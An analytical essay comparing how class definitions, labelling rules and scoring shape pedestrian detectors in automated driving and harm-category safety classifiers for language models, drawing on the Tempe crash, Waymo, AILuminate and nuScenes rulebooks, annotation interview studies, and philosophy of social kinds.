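# How defining "pedestrian" for perception systems compares with defining harm categories for language-model classifiers

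## What it means to define a class for a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. In a self-driving car, a classifier identifies pedestrians in data from cameras and other sensors. Social networks and chatbots use classifiers to flag hateful or dangerous text. Somebody has to decide which inputs belong to each class, and whatever determines this is the class definition. It may be a sentence in a policy, a large set of labelled pictures, or a habit among the people who label the data.

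### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with a human operator at the wheel. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

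Uber's system sorted everything it detected into four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, and "other" for objects it could not identify. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds it switched several times between vehicle and "other". It then classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, as "other" at 1.5 and as a bicycle again at 1.2.

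The switching was harmful because the system used an object's class to predict what it would do next. The software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. Each time the class changed, the software also dropped the object's earlier positions from its prediction. As a result, it repeatedly predicted that a woman walking steadily from left to right would either stay still or travel up the next lane. It did not predict a path fully in the SUV's way until 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms.

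A correct label would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The system did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, though it could extrapolate from their observed speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which suggests that the class definition included a crosswalk. Its later analysis, that the system could identify pedestrians but had no jaywalking goal to assign to them, better fits how the system worked. Uber's engineers therefore had two separate problems. The classifier could not reliably classify a person with a bicycle, and the system assumed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. People at Uber knew this assumption was false, since operators had met people crossing mid-block and their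 training covered it.

The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the class definition. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber afterwards added a jaywalking goal and made the software keep an object's history when its class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the newer software. Uber reported that this software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The simulation was Uber's own, and because the new software contained other changes, the result doesn't show how much each fix contributed.

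### Two pipelines

Getting a car to brake for pedestrians takes several steps, and the choices people make at each step can change what counts as a pedestrian. Content moderation involves much the same steps. Its classes are harm categories, such as hate speech, and the model that detects them is called a safety classifier.

| Step | Pedestrian detector | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Class definition | Who or what counts as a pedestrian | What counts as, for example, hate speech |
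| Labelling policy | Rules on whom to box, and how tightly | Rules on which content is a violation |
| Annotators | People who draw boxes on images | Policy staff and reviewers who judge content |
| Reference labels | Boxes, each with a class name | A verdict for each item |
| Training | The model learns to reproduce the boxes | The model learns to reproduce the verdicts |
| Score | Confidence for each box | Probability that the item is a violation |
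| Threshold | Lowest score at which a box counts | Lowest probability at which an item counts |
| Action | Brake, steer or drive on | Block, remove, pass to a reviewer or let through |

The labelling policy is the set of written rules for how annotators should label each example. Once the developers accept the annotators' labels, they use them as reference labels, the answers treated as correct in training and testing. Engineers usually call these "ground truth", a name that obscures how much human judgement went into them.

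A detector outputs a list of boxes with scores. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in YOLO, an established detector that they built into an emergency braking system for a simulated car. YOLO divides the image into a grid of cells. For each cell, it proposes boxes around possible objects, gives each box a confidence score, and predicts the class of whatever the box contains. Several boxes often land on the same object, so YOLO measures their overlap (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) and discards the redundant ones. For a street scene, the output might be two boxes marked pedestrian, one with a score of 0.91 and the other with 0.34, and the threshold determines whether the car reacts to the second.

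A safety classifier usually has nothing to locate. It takes a prompt, a chatbot's reply or a post as a whole and returns a verdict or a probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, working at Meta, state the task as follows: given a piece of content C and a policy P, estimate the probability that C violates P. Their model receives an instruction, the policy and the content as a single text. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a label with a probability attached. The final verdict is

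verdict = 1 (violation) if Pr(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is the threshold, a number between 0 and 1 that the developers tune on a separate set of examples until the errors come out in the balance they want.

Labelling at Meta starts from a written policy, but the text alone does not define the class, so policy makers first label a few hundred representative examples by hand to show what they mean. Liu and colleagues describe these examples as defining the standard. The policy teams then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week.

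### Why engineers want a requirement first

Safety engineers prefer the opposite order, with a component's requirements written down before anyone builds it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by a working group on certification, defines a requirement as an identifiable element of a specification that people can validate and against which they can verify an implementation. Validation checks that the requirement is the right one, and verification checks that the product meets it. Neither check is possible unless the requirement is written down. A tester who finds that a detector doesn't detect people on mobility scooters can call this a fault only if the requirement already counts them as pedestrians.

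The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* gives pedestrian detection as an example of a function that humans cannot define, and notes that this makes machine learning attractive for it. Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, writes of "hard-to-specify concepts" and concludes that learning from examples is most useful where a definition is missing, but that the lack of a definition also makes the component hard to assess for safety.

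How hard is it, exactly? Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a study of how the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 applies to learned components, treat the detector as a function from images to answers:

Pedestrian: image → {yes, no}

A complete specification would fix one answer for every possible image. Nobody can write such a specification, so definitions rely on two weaker kinds of statement. An input that meets a sufficient condition is definitely in the class, and an input that fails a necessary condition is definitely outside it. One proposed sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object in a standing posture with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected. This doesn't cover a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, or anyone whose head is hidden behind a parked van. The proposed necessary condition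 is a height of less than eight feet, which dogs and dustbins also meet. Any object that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one remains undecided.

Adding more conditions narrows the gap but does not close it, because of what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", and none of those has a complete definition in terms of pixels either. Rules about harmful text have the same problem. If a policy explains "hateful" using "attack" or "dehumanising", an annotator must then interpret those words.

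Salay and Czarnecki still find uses for a partial specification. When the detector's confidence is low, a car could fall back on the necessary condition and treat any object under eight feet as a pedestrian, though this would sometimes make it needlessly cautious. For plain obstacle avoidance, it may be possible to drop the term "pedestrian" and require only that the system tell objects from empty space, which ordinary code can check. They also suggest constraints from context, such as requiring a pedestrian to be within a certain distance of the road. Such constraints hold only as long as people behave as the engineers expected, as the Tempe crash showed.

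### Examples in place of a definition

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, say that a specification needs two parts. The concept specification lists what the system must perceive. For pedestrians, this includes pose, extent, movement and activity, along with conditions that change how people look, such as clothing, lighting and occlusion. The performance specification sets the distance at which the system must detect them, how quickly it must do so, and how much uncertainty is acceptable. Engineers can express performance in numbers. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that rules can only partly specify the concept, and that in practice engineers specify "pedestrian" through examples in a training set. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly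 automated vehicles* (2021) calls such data an "implicit specification" and finds no clear way to restate it in a formal language.

If the data are the specification, the annotators help write it. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) point out that annotators work from their own concept of what they label. They cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent with their first labels. People in photographs may well be easier to label than web pages, so the figure should not be applied to pedestrians, but it does show that even one person's concept can change over time. Planning ahead does not remove the problem. One interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study with practitioners,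 described how hard it is to know in advance which classes a project will need and how to combine them.

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues at Bosch and the University of York try to derive requirements for the data from a safety requirement for the vehicle. They begin with a rule for the car, which they call Ego: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." From this they derive that the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, the distance they allow for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h. The detector may miss a person in no more than one frame in five, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. "Close to the crossing" means within one metre, and the system is to assume that anyone that close intends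 to cross.

The training data requirements, further down the list, specify that a box around a pedestrian must contain the whole body and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would. All pedestrians in the images "must be correctly labelled", but the list never defines "pedestrian". The chain of requirements includes numbers for distance, timing and box size, but annotators have to decide what counts as a pedestrian.

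The exercise was still useful because it revealed problems that a developer with only an accuracy figure would have missed. Gauerhof and colleagues compared JAAD, a public dataset, with their list and found no people with disabilities, nobody running and nobody carrying an umbrella. They judged its coverage of skin colour and ethnicity inadequate, and they could find no account of how its makers had checked the bounding boxes. To keep the scenario simple, Gauerhof and colleagues also explicitly assumed that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, an assumption that had failed in Tempe two years earlier.

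Rahimi proposes extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for a concept such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in a dataset and in the model trained on it. This sounds feasible for pedestrians, though laborious. People may struggle to write a rule for what counts as a pedestrian, but hardly anyone would dispute that a car has to stop for a wheelchair user on a crossing. It is much less obvious that anyone could assemble such a benchmark for hate speech. A car can also brake for any solid object, whatever its class, but a moderation system has no similar cruder test to fall back on.

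Neither "pedestrian" nor "hateful" can easily be captured by a complete rule, and developers rely on labelled examples for much of the definition of each. If that is the only difficulty, moderation can borrow heavily from perception safety, using partial specifications, data requirements and audits for missing cases. It can borrow less if people who understand the same post equally well still disagree about whether it is hateful.

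## Written labelling rules as the working specification

Developers who define a class through examples still have to tell annotators what to label, and the class name alone doesn't settle every case. An annotator might ask whether to label a woman on an electric scooter, or a builder standing on the back of a truck, as a pedestrian. Each answer becomes a rule, and the rules eventually form a rulebook for the class.

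### Two rulebooks compared

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, publishes sensor recordings from its cars for researchers and keeps the dataset's labelling specification in a public code repository. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reproduces eleven rules for pedestrians from it.

A comparable rulebook for harmful text comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether a chatbot resists prompts meant to draw out dangerous or undesirable replies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve hazard categories of version 1.0, including hate. Version 1.1, released in February 2025, added French and also has twelve categories (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025).

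Labelling rules for pedestrians and for harm categories both contain a core definition of the class, inclusions and exclusions that settle cases the definition leaves open, and boundary conventions that specify exactly what annotators are labelling.

| Job | Pedestrian (Waymo) | Hate (AILuminate 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Core definition | Any object that is recognisable as a pedestrian and at least partly visible | A response that demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics |
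| Inclusions | People on kick scooters, Segways or skateboards; people standing on top of a car or truck, or on a flatbed | None listed |
| Exclusions | People on bicycles, who are cyclists; people inside vehicles; mannequins and other likenesses; objects too unclear to identify | Demeaning people for their profession, politics or criminal history; characters in a story; educational and documentary material |
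| Boundary conventions | The label covers the person plus a scooter, a small child in their arms or a carried object under two metres. It leaves out larger objects, pushed bicycles and shopping carts. A child in a stroller gets a separate box, as do people who overlap in the image | Judge the response, not the prompt; treat truly ambiguous content as benign; no need to name the category violated |

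Waymo's core definition is circular, because it tells annotators to label whatever they recognise as a pedestrian. The other rules mostly determine who counts as one, and ordinary usage would not predict all of them. Someone riding an electric scooter is a pedestrian, but someone riding a bicycle at the same speed is a cyclist. A passenger in a truck's cab gets no label, while a worker standing on its flatbed does. Waymo gives no reasons for these choices in its list.

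The two-metre rule determines only how much of what a person carries belongs in the label, not whether the person is a pedestrian. The label includes an umbrella but excludes a three-metre ladder. It also excludes a bicycle the person is pushing, whatever its length. Under these rules, the woman in Tempe would have been a pedestrian, and her label would have excluded her bicycle.

The list does not mention wheelchairs. An annotator would probably label a wheelchair user as a pedestrian under the core definition, but would have to guess whether to include the chair in the label, like a scooter, or leave it out, like a shopping cart.

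AILuminate's hate category has a fuller core definition, but annotators still have to interpret "demean or dehumanize" and decide which personal characteristics are "sensitive". The definition gives three examples of characteristics that don't count but none of characteristics that do. Most annotators would think of race and religion, but they might disagree about caste, body weight or a past illness.

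AILuminate's boundary conventions specify which text to judge, since a chatbot's reply has no outline to trace. Annotators judge the response and use the prompt only as context. Unlike Waymo's annotators, they don't have to choose a category. Although AILuminate places hate-motivated violence under violent crimes and other hate-motivated crimes under nonviolent crimes, annotators need only decide whether a response is unacceptable under any category. This avoids arguments about which category applies, but a "violating" label doesn't record which definition the annotator applied, so the labels alone can't be used to assess how well the hate definition works.

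Other AILuminate categories have rules closer to Waymo's two-metre rule. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, annotators check whether the response contains a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is correct. For defamation, a false and damaging claim is acceptable if its subject died at least 25 years ago and unacceptable if the subject is alive. Numbers and visible markers make verdicts easier to reproduce, though they can still leave gaps. The defamation rule, for example, doesn't cover people who died less than 25 years ago. The hate category has no such marker, since a list of slurs would miss insults phrased politely.

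### Text, labels and scores

An ordinary detector learns from the labels, without access to the written rules. Its developers judge it by a score, which depends on further rules about which labels count. The specification therefore consists of the written rules, the labels that annotators actually assign, and the scoring rules, and these can conflict.

Vats and colleagues ran into a conflict between the first two. They wanted to test whether a model could follow Waymo's written rules, but Waymo's labels often break those rules. In one scene, the labels follow the rule on small carried items and then break it shortly afterwards. Vats and colleagues therefore searched by hand for images whose labels complied, collected 130, and drew 101 of them at random for their test.

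The evidence doesn't show how often the labels break the rules, so "often" could mean one image in three or one in fifty. The violations shown are also in segmentation masks, which mark the exact pixels of an object, while Waymo may have written the rules for boxes. Waymo's camera boxes cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, while a longer class list on its website separates bicyclists from motorcyclists, so the people who drew the masks may have had different instructions. Whatever the instructions were, masks that include carried items at one moment and omit them the next can't both be following the same rule.

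Scoring rules can change what a class includes even when the labels stay the same. *nuScenes* describes a driving dataset from the United States and Singapore with annotations for 23 classes. Its object-detection task merges similar classes and removes those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which leaves ten. Adults, children, police officers and construction workers all become "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers and a class called "personal mobility" become "void", which the task does not score, so a detector loses no points for missing a wheelchair.

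Rarity alone does not explain why nuScenes leaves wheelchair users out of its scoring, because its makers could have merged them into a larger class. They evidently judged police officers similar enough to other pedestrians to merge, and wheelchair users not similar enough, but the paper doesn't explain why. The judgement is reasonable if similarity means shape, since a police officer on foot looks much like anyone else on foot. It makes little sense for a car, which has to stop for police officers and wheelchair users alike. Unlike JAAD, nuScenes does include wheelchair users in its data, and leaves them out only when scoring.

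AILuminate has the same three layers, but outsiders can inspect less of them. Human annotators rate a small percentage of the responses, and a group of language models rates the rest. MLCommons keeps the exact models and their training data confidential. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer with access to this evaluator could use it to filter a chatbot's replies and earn a perfect score without the chatbot being perfectly safe. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from making the comparison between labels and rules that Vats and colleagues made for Waymo.

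AILuminate's grades also depend on how each chatbot compares with a reference system, which the definition of hate does not mention. A chatbot with more than three times as many violating responses as the reference gets "Poor", and one with more than 1.5 times as many gets "Fair". If MLCommons adopted a safer reference system, a chatbot could drop a grade even though neither it nor the policy had changed.

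MLCommons designed its test prompts to be clear cut and easy to assess, and it warns that applying automatic evaluation to subjective criteria introduces noise. Clear prompts reduce that noise, but they also show less about how a category applies to disputed cases. Vats and colleagues' 101 images may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since scenes that annotators labelled correctly are probably easier than average.

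When the written labelling rules, the labels and the scoring rules conflict, the model learns from the labels, and its developers report results based on the scoring rules. The written rules have an effect only if someone goes back to them and corrects the labels and scoring rules to match.

### What annotation teams report

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 interviews about what goes wrong with annotation rules, held between September 2024 and February 2025 with 20 people at companies and research organisations working on automated driving. The paper groups their answers into five problems: rules that miss rare cases, ambiguous wording, rules that change during a project, inconsistent rules across teams and vendors, and shortages of money, staff, time and adequate tools.

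One example of a vague definition from Saeeda and colleagues is whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. Adding a rule for every such case creates other problems. One interviewee said that guidelines cannot be concise and also cover all the details, and another said that each attempt to pin down the edge cases uncovers more exceptions. Saeeda and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that guidelines often exceed 140 pages. Few annotators are likely to remember that much, so they may apply longer guidelines less consistently, even if those guidelines cover more cases.

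Even a short rule can be ambiguous. One interviewee gave the example of an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object, which annotators may interpret in different ways. Others said that annotators sometimes don't know why they are labelling something, which makes it harder to work out what an unclear rule is for.

Budgets also affect the labels. One interviewee said manual checks were cut from 10% to 5% of the work. Another estimated that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling the data properly would have.

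Saeeda and colleagues describe traceable, version-controlled guidelines as typical industry practice. Yet one of their interviewees called the writing of annotation requirements "mostly an ad hoc process", and another said his team could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Companies may have a formal policy of version control but fail to follow it under deadline pressure, or practice may differ between companies. The study relies on reports from a small group of people in Europe and did not inspect labels, so it cannot show how much each problem harms a detector.

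### Writing the requirements down

Some of the same researchers then proposed a remedy in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025), which divides the rulebook into two documents.

The carmaker, the team that supplies the data and the annotation company fill in the first document together, before labelling starts. This Annotation Negotiation Card records what the system is for, where it will operate, which legal limits apply, which classes and tools the annotators will use, how reviewers will check the work, and who may change the rules. The second document contains the individual rules, each in a fixed form:

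When *stimulus*, in *context*, the annotator shall *action*, with *constraint*.

Each rule also comes with a reason, a test of compliance, a visual example and a link back to the Card. For example, if a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the annotator draws a box around the whole body, estimating where the feet are on the ground. The stated reason is that the path-prediction software needs the full body to calculate where the person is going.

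Waymo's camera boxes, by contrast, cover only the visible parts of a pedestrian. Either convention can work, but training a detector on both kinds of data would teach it two different boxes for the same pedestrian. If the reason is written next to the rule, a team can see which convention its software needs.

Peng and colleagues' worked example also divides people into classes differently from Waymo. A pedestrian is any live person on foot, including someone pushing a bicycle. Anyone on a bicycle, electric scooter or skateboard is a "rider", because scooters move faster than walkers and the car needs to brake earlier. A person on a scooter is a pedestrian in Waymo's dataset but a rider here. Wheelchair users are also riders, with an extra tag that marks them as slower for the prediction software. Unlike Waymo's list and the nuScenes mapping, the example gives a reason for this choice, so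 an engineer who disagrees with it can see why it was made.

Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS by comparing its parts with a list of 18 types of annotation error from earlier research, and concluded that it addresses at least one root cause of every type. The Card covers 29 of the 44 root causes and the rule template covers 18. They take this as a sign that many errors begin with poor agreement between the parties rather than careless labelling. These numbers reflect what DARS is designed to address and don't measure how many errors it prevents. Peng and colleagues have yet to deploy it in a working annotation project, and they acknowledge that their own bias may have influenced the comparison.

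A more carefully worded rule might have done little to prevent the inconsistencies in Waymo's masks, because Waymo already had a precise rule on carried items, assuming it applied to the masks. A weekly audit of 10% of the labels, as in the DARS example, seems more likely to catch such errors.

Peng and colleagues developed DARS for cars, and they caution that subjectivity in language tasks may raise different problems. The administrative parts should transfer easily to hate speech, since a moderation team also benefits from a named owner for its rules and a record of which version each batch of labels followed. The reason field is harder to fill in. It can cite the requirements of the braking or prediction software when the label is for a pedestrian, but for a joke about a religious group it would have to cite somebody's decision about acceptable speech, and people may then ask why that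 person gets to decide.

### Who has authority over the text

In automated driving, the people who build the system usually write the annotation rules. Saeeda and colleagues found that safety specialists and perception engineers typically do this work. Companies combine their own protocols with standards such as ISO 26262. In the DARS example, the head of the data team owns the rules and must approve any change to them.

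The official owner of the labelling rules does not decide every case. A quality expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that a supervisor may change an annotator's label because the two interpret it differently. Where the rules are unclear, the supervisor's interpretation becomes the rule, and the owner may never hear about it.

Authority over harm categories is more dispersed. A platform can write its own policy, as Meta's policy teams do. MLCommons wanted a shared international minimum, and it expects some AI providers to be stricter. Its working group was open to anyone and made design decisions by consensus, though most participants were researchers and engineers. *AILUMINATE* lists among its contributors employees of Meta, Google and Cohere, which build the kind of chatbot the benchmark grades. Their experience is useful, but they also have an interest in where the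 boundary falls.

Local experts have had more influence on the test material than on the definitions. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes how the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech wrote Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes, because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture. Tattle worked with social workers, journalists, psychologists and researchers to produce 1,000 prompts for each category. But version 1.0 treats all locales the same way, so Tattle's expertise shaped the prompts without changing the definition used to judge a chatbot's answers.

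A vendor that writes its own product's labelling rules can improve its scores by narrowing a class. It may do this unintentionally, because removing a rare class can look like routine data cleaning, as it does in nuScenes. An outside tester who adopts the vendor's definition will not notice what is missing. Publishing the rules helps, provided the vendor also publishes any class mapping it applies before scoring.

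A vendor can also keep a category's name and change its content. The software company Akka has a documentation page, *Hazard reference*, that lists categories under AILuminate's name. The page describes hate as attacking people "by protected characteristic", but omits AILuminate's mention of demeaning or dehumanising them and its exceptions for stories and education. Its defamation entry covers false statements about organisations, whereas AILuminate's definition covers only people. The entries may be summaries that do not determine what Akka's software flags.

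Researchers can also change a definition by shortening it. Vats and colleagues work from a condensed version of Waymo's rules that excludes "indoor pedestrians", a phrase that does not appear in the official rules they reproduce. The condensed version would therefore exclude a person visible through a shop window, whom the official rules would count as a pedestrian if an annotator recognised them as one.

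## What makes a label true for a pedestrian and for a harm

An annotator who labels part of an image "pedestrian" or a chatbot's reply "hateful" makes a claim about the world. Labelling rules determine which word to use, but the label is wrong if what the rule requires isn't there. What has to be there and how to show that an annotator made a mistake both vary from class to class.

### Physical, causal and social facts

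Suppose an annotator draws a box around a shape behind a parked van and labels it a pedestrian. The annotator is claiming that a human body is there, which is a matter of physical fact. The image may not show enough to be sure, but someone standing behind the van could check, and their opinions about traffic would not affect what they found.

Suppose a chatbot explains how to produce a poisonous gas, and an annotator labels the reply dangerous because it would help someone make a weapon. This is a causal claim, and its truth depends on whether the steps work and on what the reader already knows and owns. Checking whether the steps work takes an expert or an experiment. An annotator who isn't a chemist can't tell a recipe that works from one that fails, and so may only be recording how dangerous the text sounds.

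Finally, suppose a post says that followers of a certain religion make bad neighbours, and an annotator labels it hateful because it demeans a protected group. Whether the group is protected is a social fact, determined by a law or a policy. Whether the post demeans the group is a normative question, because demeaning people means treating them as worth less than they are. Two annotators could agree about what the author meant and how every reader reacted, and still disagree about whether the post was demeaning.

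AILuminate's taxonomy includes categories that depend on physical, causal, and social or normative claims. The category for chemical, biological and other indiscriminate weapons is largely causal, and the hate category is largely social and normative. Defamation combines all three, because whether the subject is alive is a physical fact, whether a claim would damage their reputation is a causal one, and what counts as a good reputation depends on what a community respects. A "violating" label doesn't name a category, so it can stand for any of these claims.

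A single definition can also combine a judgment about language with a claim about its effects. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) quotes a 2018 definition of toxic speech as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion". Researchers could count how many people leave, but no count would show that the language was unreasonable. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a critique of a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, objects that the tool relied on a behavioural effect that researchers dispute, and that its developers never fixed the scope of what it measured. Researchers then used its scores to study hate speech, which differs from toxicity as defined here because a calm essay arguing that some group should lose the vote might make nobody leave.

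### Facts that depend on acceptance

In *Social Ontology*, an account of how social facts can exist, the philosopher John Searle (2006) separates observer-independent facts, such as the gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon, from observer-relative ones, such as a piece of paper's being a twenty-dollar bill. He tests for the difference by asking whether the fact could have existed without any conscious agents. He calls the test rough, and pedestrians show why. The test would class their existence as observer-relative because they are themselves conscious agents, but a body on the road is there whether or not anyone thinks so.

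Observer-relative facts like those in law and money have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Searle imagines a village wall that decays into a line of stones. If the villagers still accept that nobody may cross, the stones serve as a boundary, though they couldn't physically stop anyone. Such facts can build on one another. Certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, and the promise as a contract. Similarly, in moderation, a string of words counts as an insult, an insult aimed at a religious group counts as hate speech, and hate speech counts as a violation.

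When people change the definition of a harm, the correct label for a text can change even though the text stays the same. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu about hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. After a policy change, 10,000 of the posts had a different correct label, which Lu and colleagues call a "policy-dependent ground-truth label". They built the set to test how systems adapt to new policies, so one in five is not an estimate of the share of labels a typical policy change would alter.

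A fact can depend on people's attitudes without being a matter of opinion. Anyone who denies that a valid banknote is money is mistaken. Searle contrasts such cases with the claim that Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens, which is a matter of opinion. "This post breaks version 3 of the policy" can be true in the same way as a claim about money, provided the people who apply the policy interpret it the same way. "This post is hateful" seems closer to the claim about painters. If half a society accepts that a joke counts as hateful and the other half does not, Searle's account seems to leave no fact for an annotator to get right.

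*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) accepts this conclusion and treats each annotation of hate speech as a valid expression of one person's perspective, instead of measuring it against a single objective label. This represents the disagreement more accurately than a ground truth that half the annotators would reject, but some annotations are mistakes even by the annotator's own standards, such as when someone misses sarcasm or doesn't recognise a slur.

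The groups that a hate policy protects are often also social kinds, meaning classes whose members share a position in society. In *Gender and Race* (2000), the philosopher Sally Haslanger defines gender this way, by how others view and treat a person and how law, economy and custom structure that person's life, rather than by the person's body. If she is right, an annotator can't tell whether a remark demeans a subordinate group without knowing who is subordinate to whom where it appears. AILuminate 1.0 uses a single definition for all locales, which doesn't account for these local differences.

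### Classes that react to being classified

People can respond to a classification in ways that change it. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect, and his easiest example is multiple personality. Hacking (2006) writes in *Kinds of People* that a few sensational cases appeared around 1970 and some psychiatrists began diagnosing it. At first, patients had the symptoms their doctors expected, with two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities became part of the disorder's standard description. Tsou (2025), in a critical review of Hacking's account, contrasts such classifications with "quark", "electron" and "sulfur", which get no feedback from the things they classify.

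This effect takes more than a name. Hacking lists five elements that interact: the classification, the people it covers, the institutions around them, what experts and the public believe about those people, and the experts themselves. Hate speech has all five. The people are those who post it and those it targets, the institutions include platforms and courts, and the experts include the policy staff who write the rules.

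The people who write texts, and the people those texts target, react to labels. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, notes that re-appropriation, in which members of a group take over a slur and use it themselves, blurs the line between harmful speech and empowerment. The word then has a new use, so labels collected earlier may be wrong for later posts. Evasion is different, because someone who disguises an insult to get past a filter still means the insult.

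Pedestrians react to cars too. If people learn that driverless cars always brake, some may step into the road sooner. A prediction about their path could then fail, but the label would remain true because there would still be a person on the road. Hacking once distinguished "interactive" kinds from natural ones, but by 2006 he had rejected the distinction and held that neither term picks out a clear class. His later view suggests checking each harm category for looping separately, rather than concluding that hate speech belongs to a looping class and pedestrians to a stable one. Instructions for making a poison, for example, probably loop very little.

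### Disputes that a definition does not end

Some disagreements end once people settle on a definition. People who dispute whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what would prove one of them wrong, but people who dispute whether it is a work of art may not, because they disagree about what the term should mean. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that for some concepts such disputes are endless but still reasonable, with proper arguments and evidence on each side.

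His model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The champions are whoever plays best, with no points or judges to decide it. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and each team's supporters call it the true champion because they have different ideas of what good bowling is.

Gallie sets five defining conditions for a contested concept. The concept must be used to credit a valued achievement, the achievement must be complex, and people must be able to rank its parts in different orders of importance. The achievement must also be open to change as circumstances change. Each side must know that others contest its use of the word and understand something of their criteria. Two more conditions separate contested concepts from muddled ones. All sides must trace their use back to a shared exemplar, and it must be at least plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain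 or develop what was good in that exemplar.

"Hateful" fails the first condition as written, because it is a term of condemnation. The most likely fix is to treat the contested concept as the ideal that hateful speech violates, perhaps equal respect, which resembles Gallie's own examples of democracy and social justice. People who agree that respect matters can still give different weight to a speaker's intention, the choice of words and the effect on the target, much as the supporters weigh speed and direction differently. The condition about rivalry is harder to meet. Decades of argument may improve a society's idea of respect, but Gallie admits that competition can do too much harm, for instance if it creates savage political divisions.

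Many disagreements over hate labels may come from confused terminology. According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, researchers have applied "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" to effectively the same data. If one annotator uses "hateful" to mean rude and another uses it to mean discriminatory, separate labels for rudeness and discrimination would resolve the disagreement. A labelling team can try splitting the label before concluding that a concept is contested. If the annotators still disagree about "discriminatory" after the split, Gallie's explanation becomes more likely.

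Gallie remarks in a footnote that one person's proper use of a contested concept in one situation gives others no sure guide to that person's next use of it, which may be equally proper. This is a problem for a harm classifier that learns from past verdicts, because it relies on them as a guide to later ones. Old labels on photographs of pedestrians have this problem only where the labelling convention changes, if at all.

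### What a label measures

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. They call the thing a construct and the procedure for measuring it an operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, introduce these ideas to computer scientists, who they say tend to confuse the two. Their simplest example is a person's height:

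ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the true height, ĥₙ is the nth measurement and εₙ is its error. If the errors are random and centre on zero, the average of many measurements approaches h. The same reasoning supports asking several annotators to mark the edge of a pedestrian and averaging their marks.

Averaging labels works less well for hate. Suppose a share p of annotators hold a concept under which a post is hateful, the rest hold one under which it isn't, and nobody makes a mistake. If 1 stands for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful", the average approaches p as we hire more annotators from the same population. But p describes that population, and there may be no h for the average to approach. How often annotators divide this way is an empirical question.

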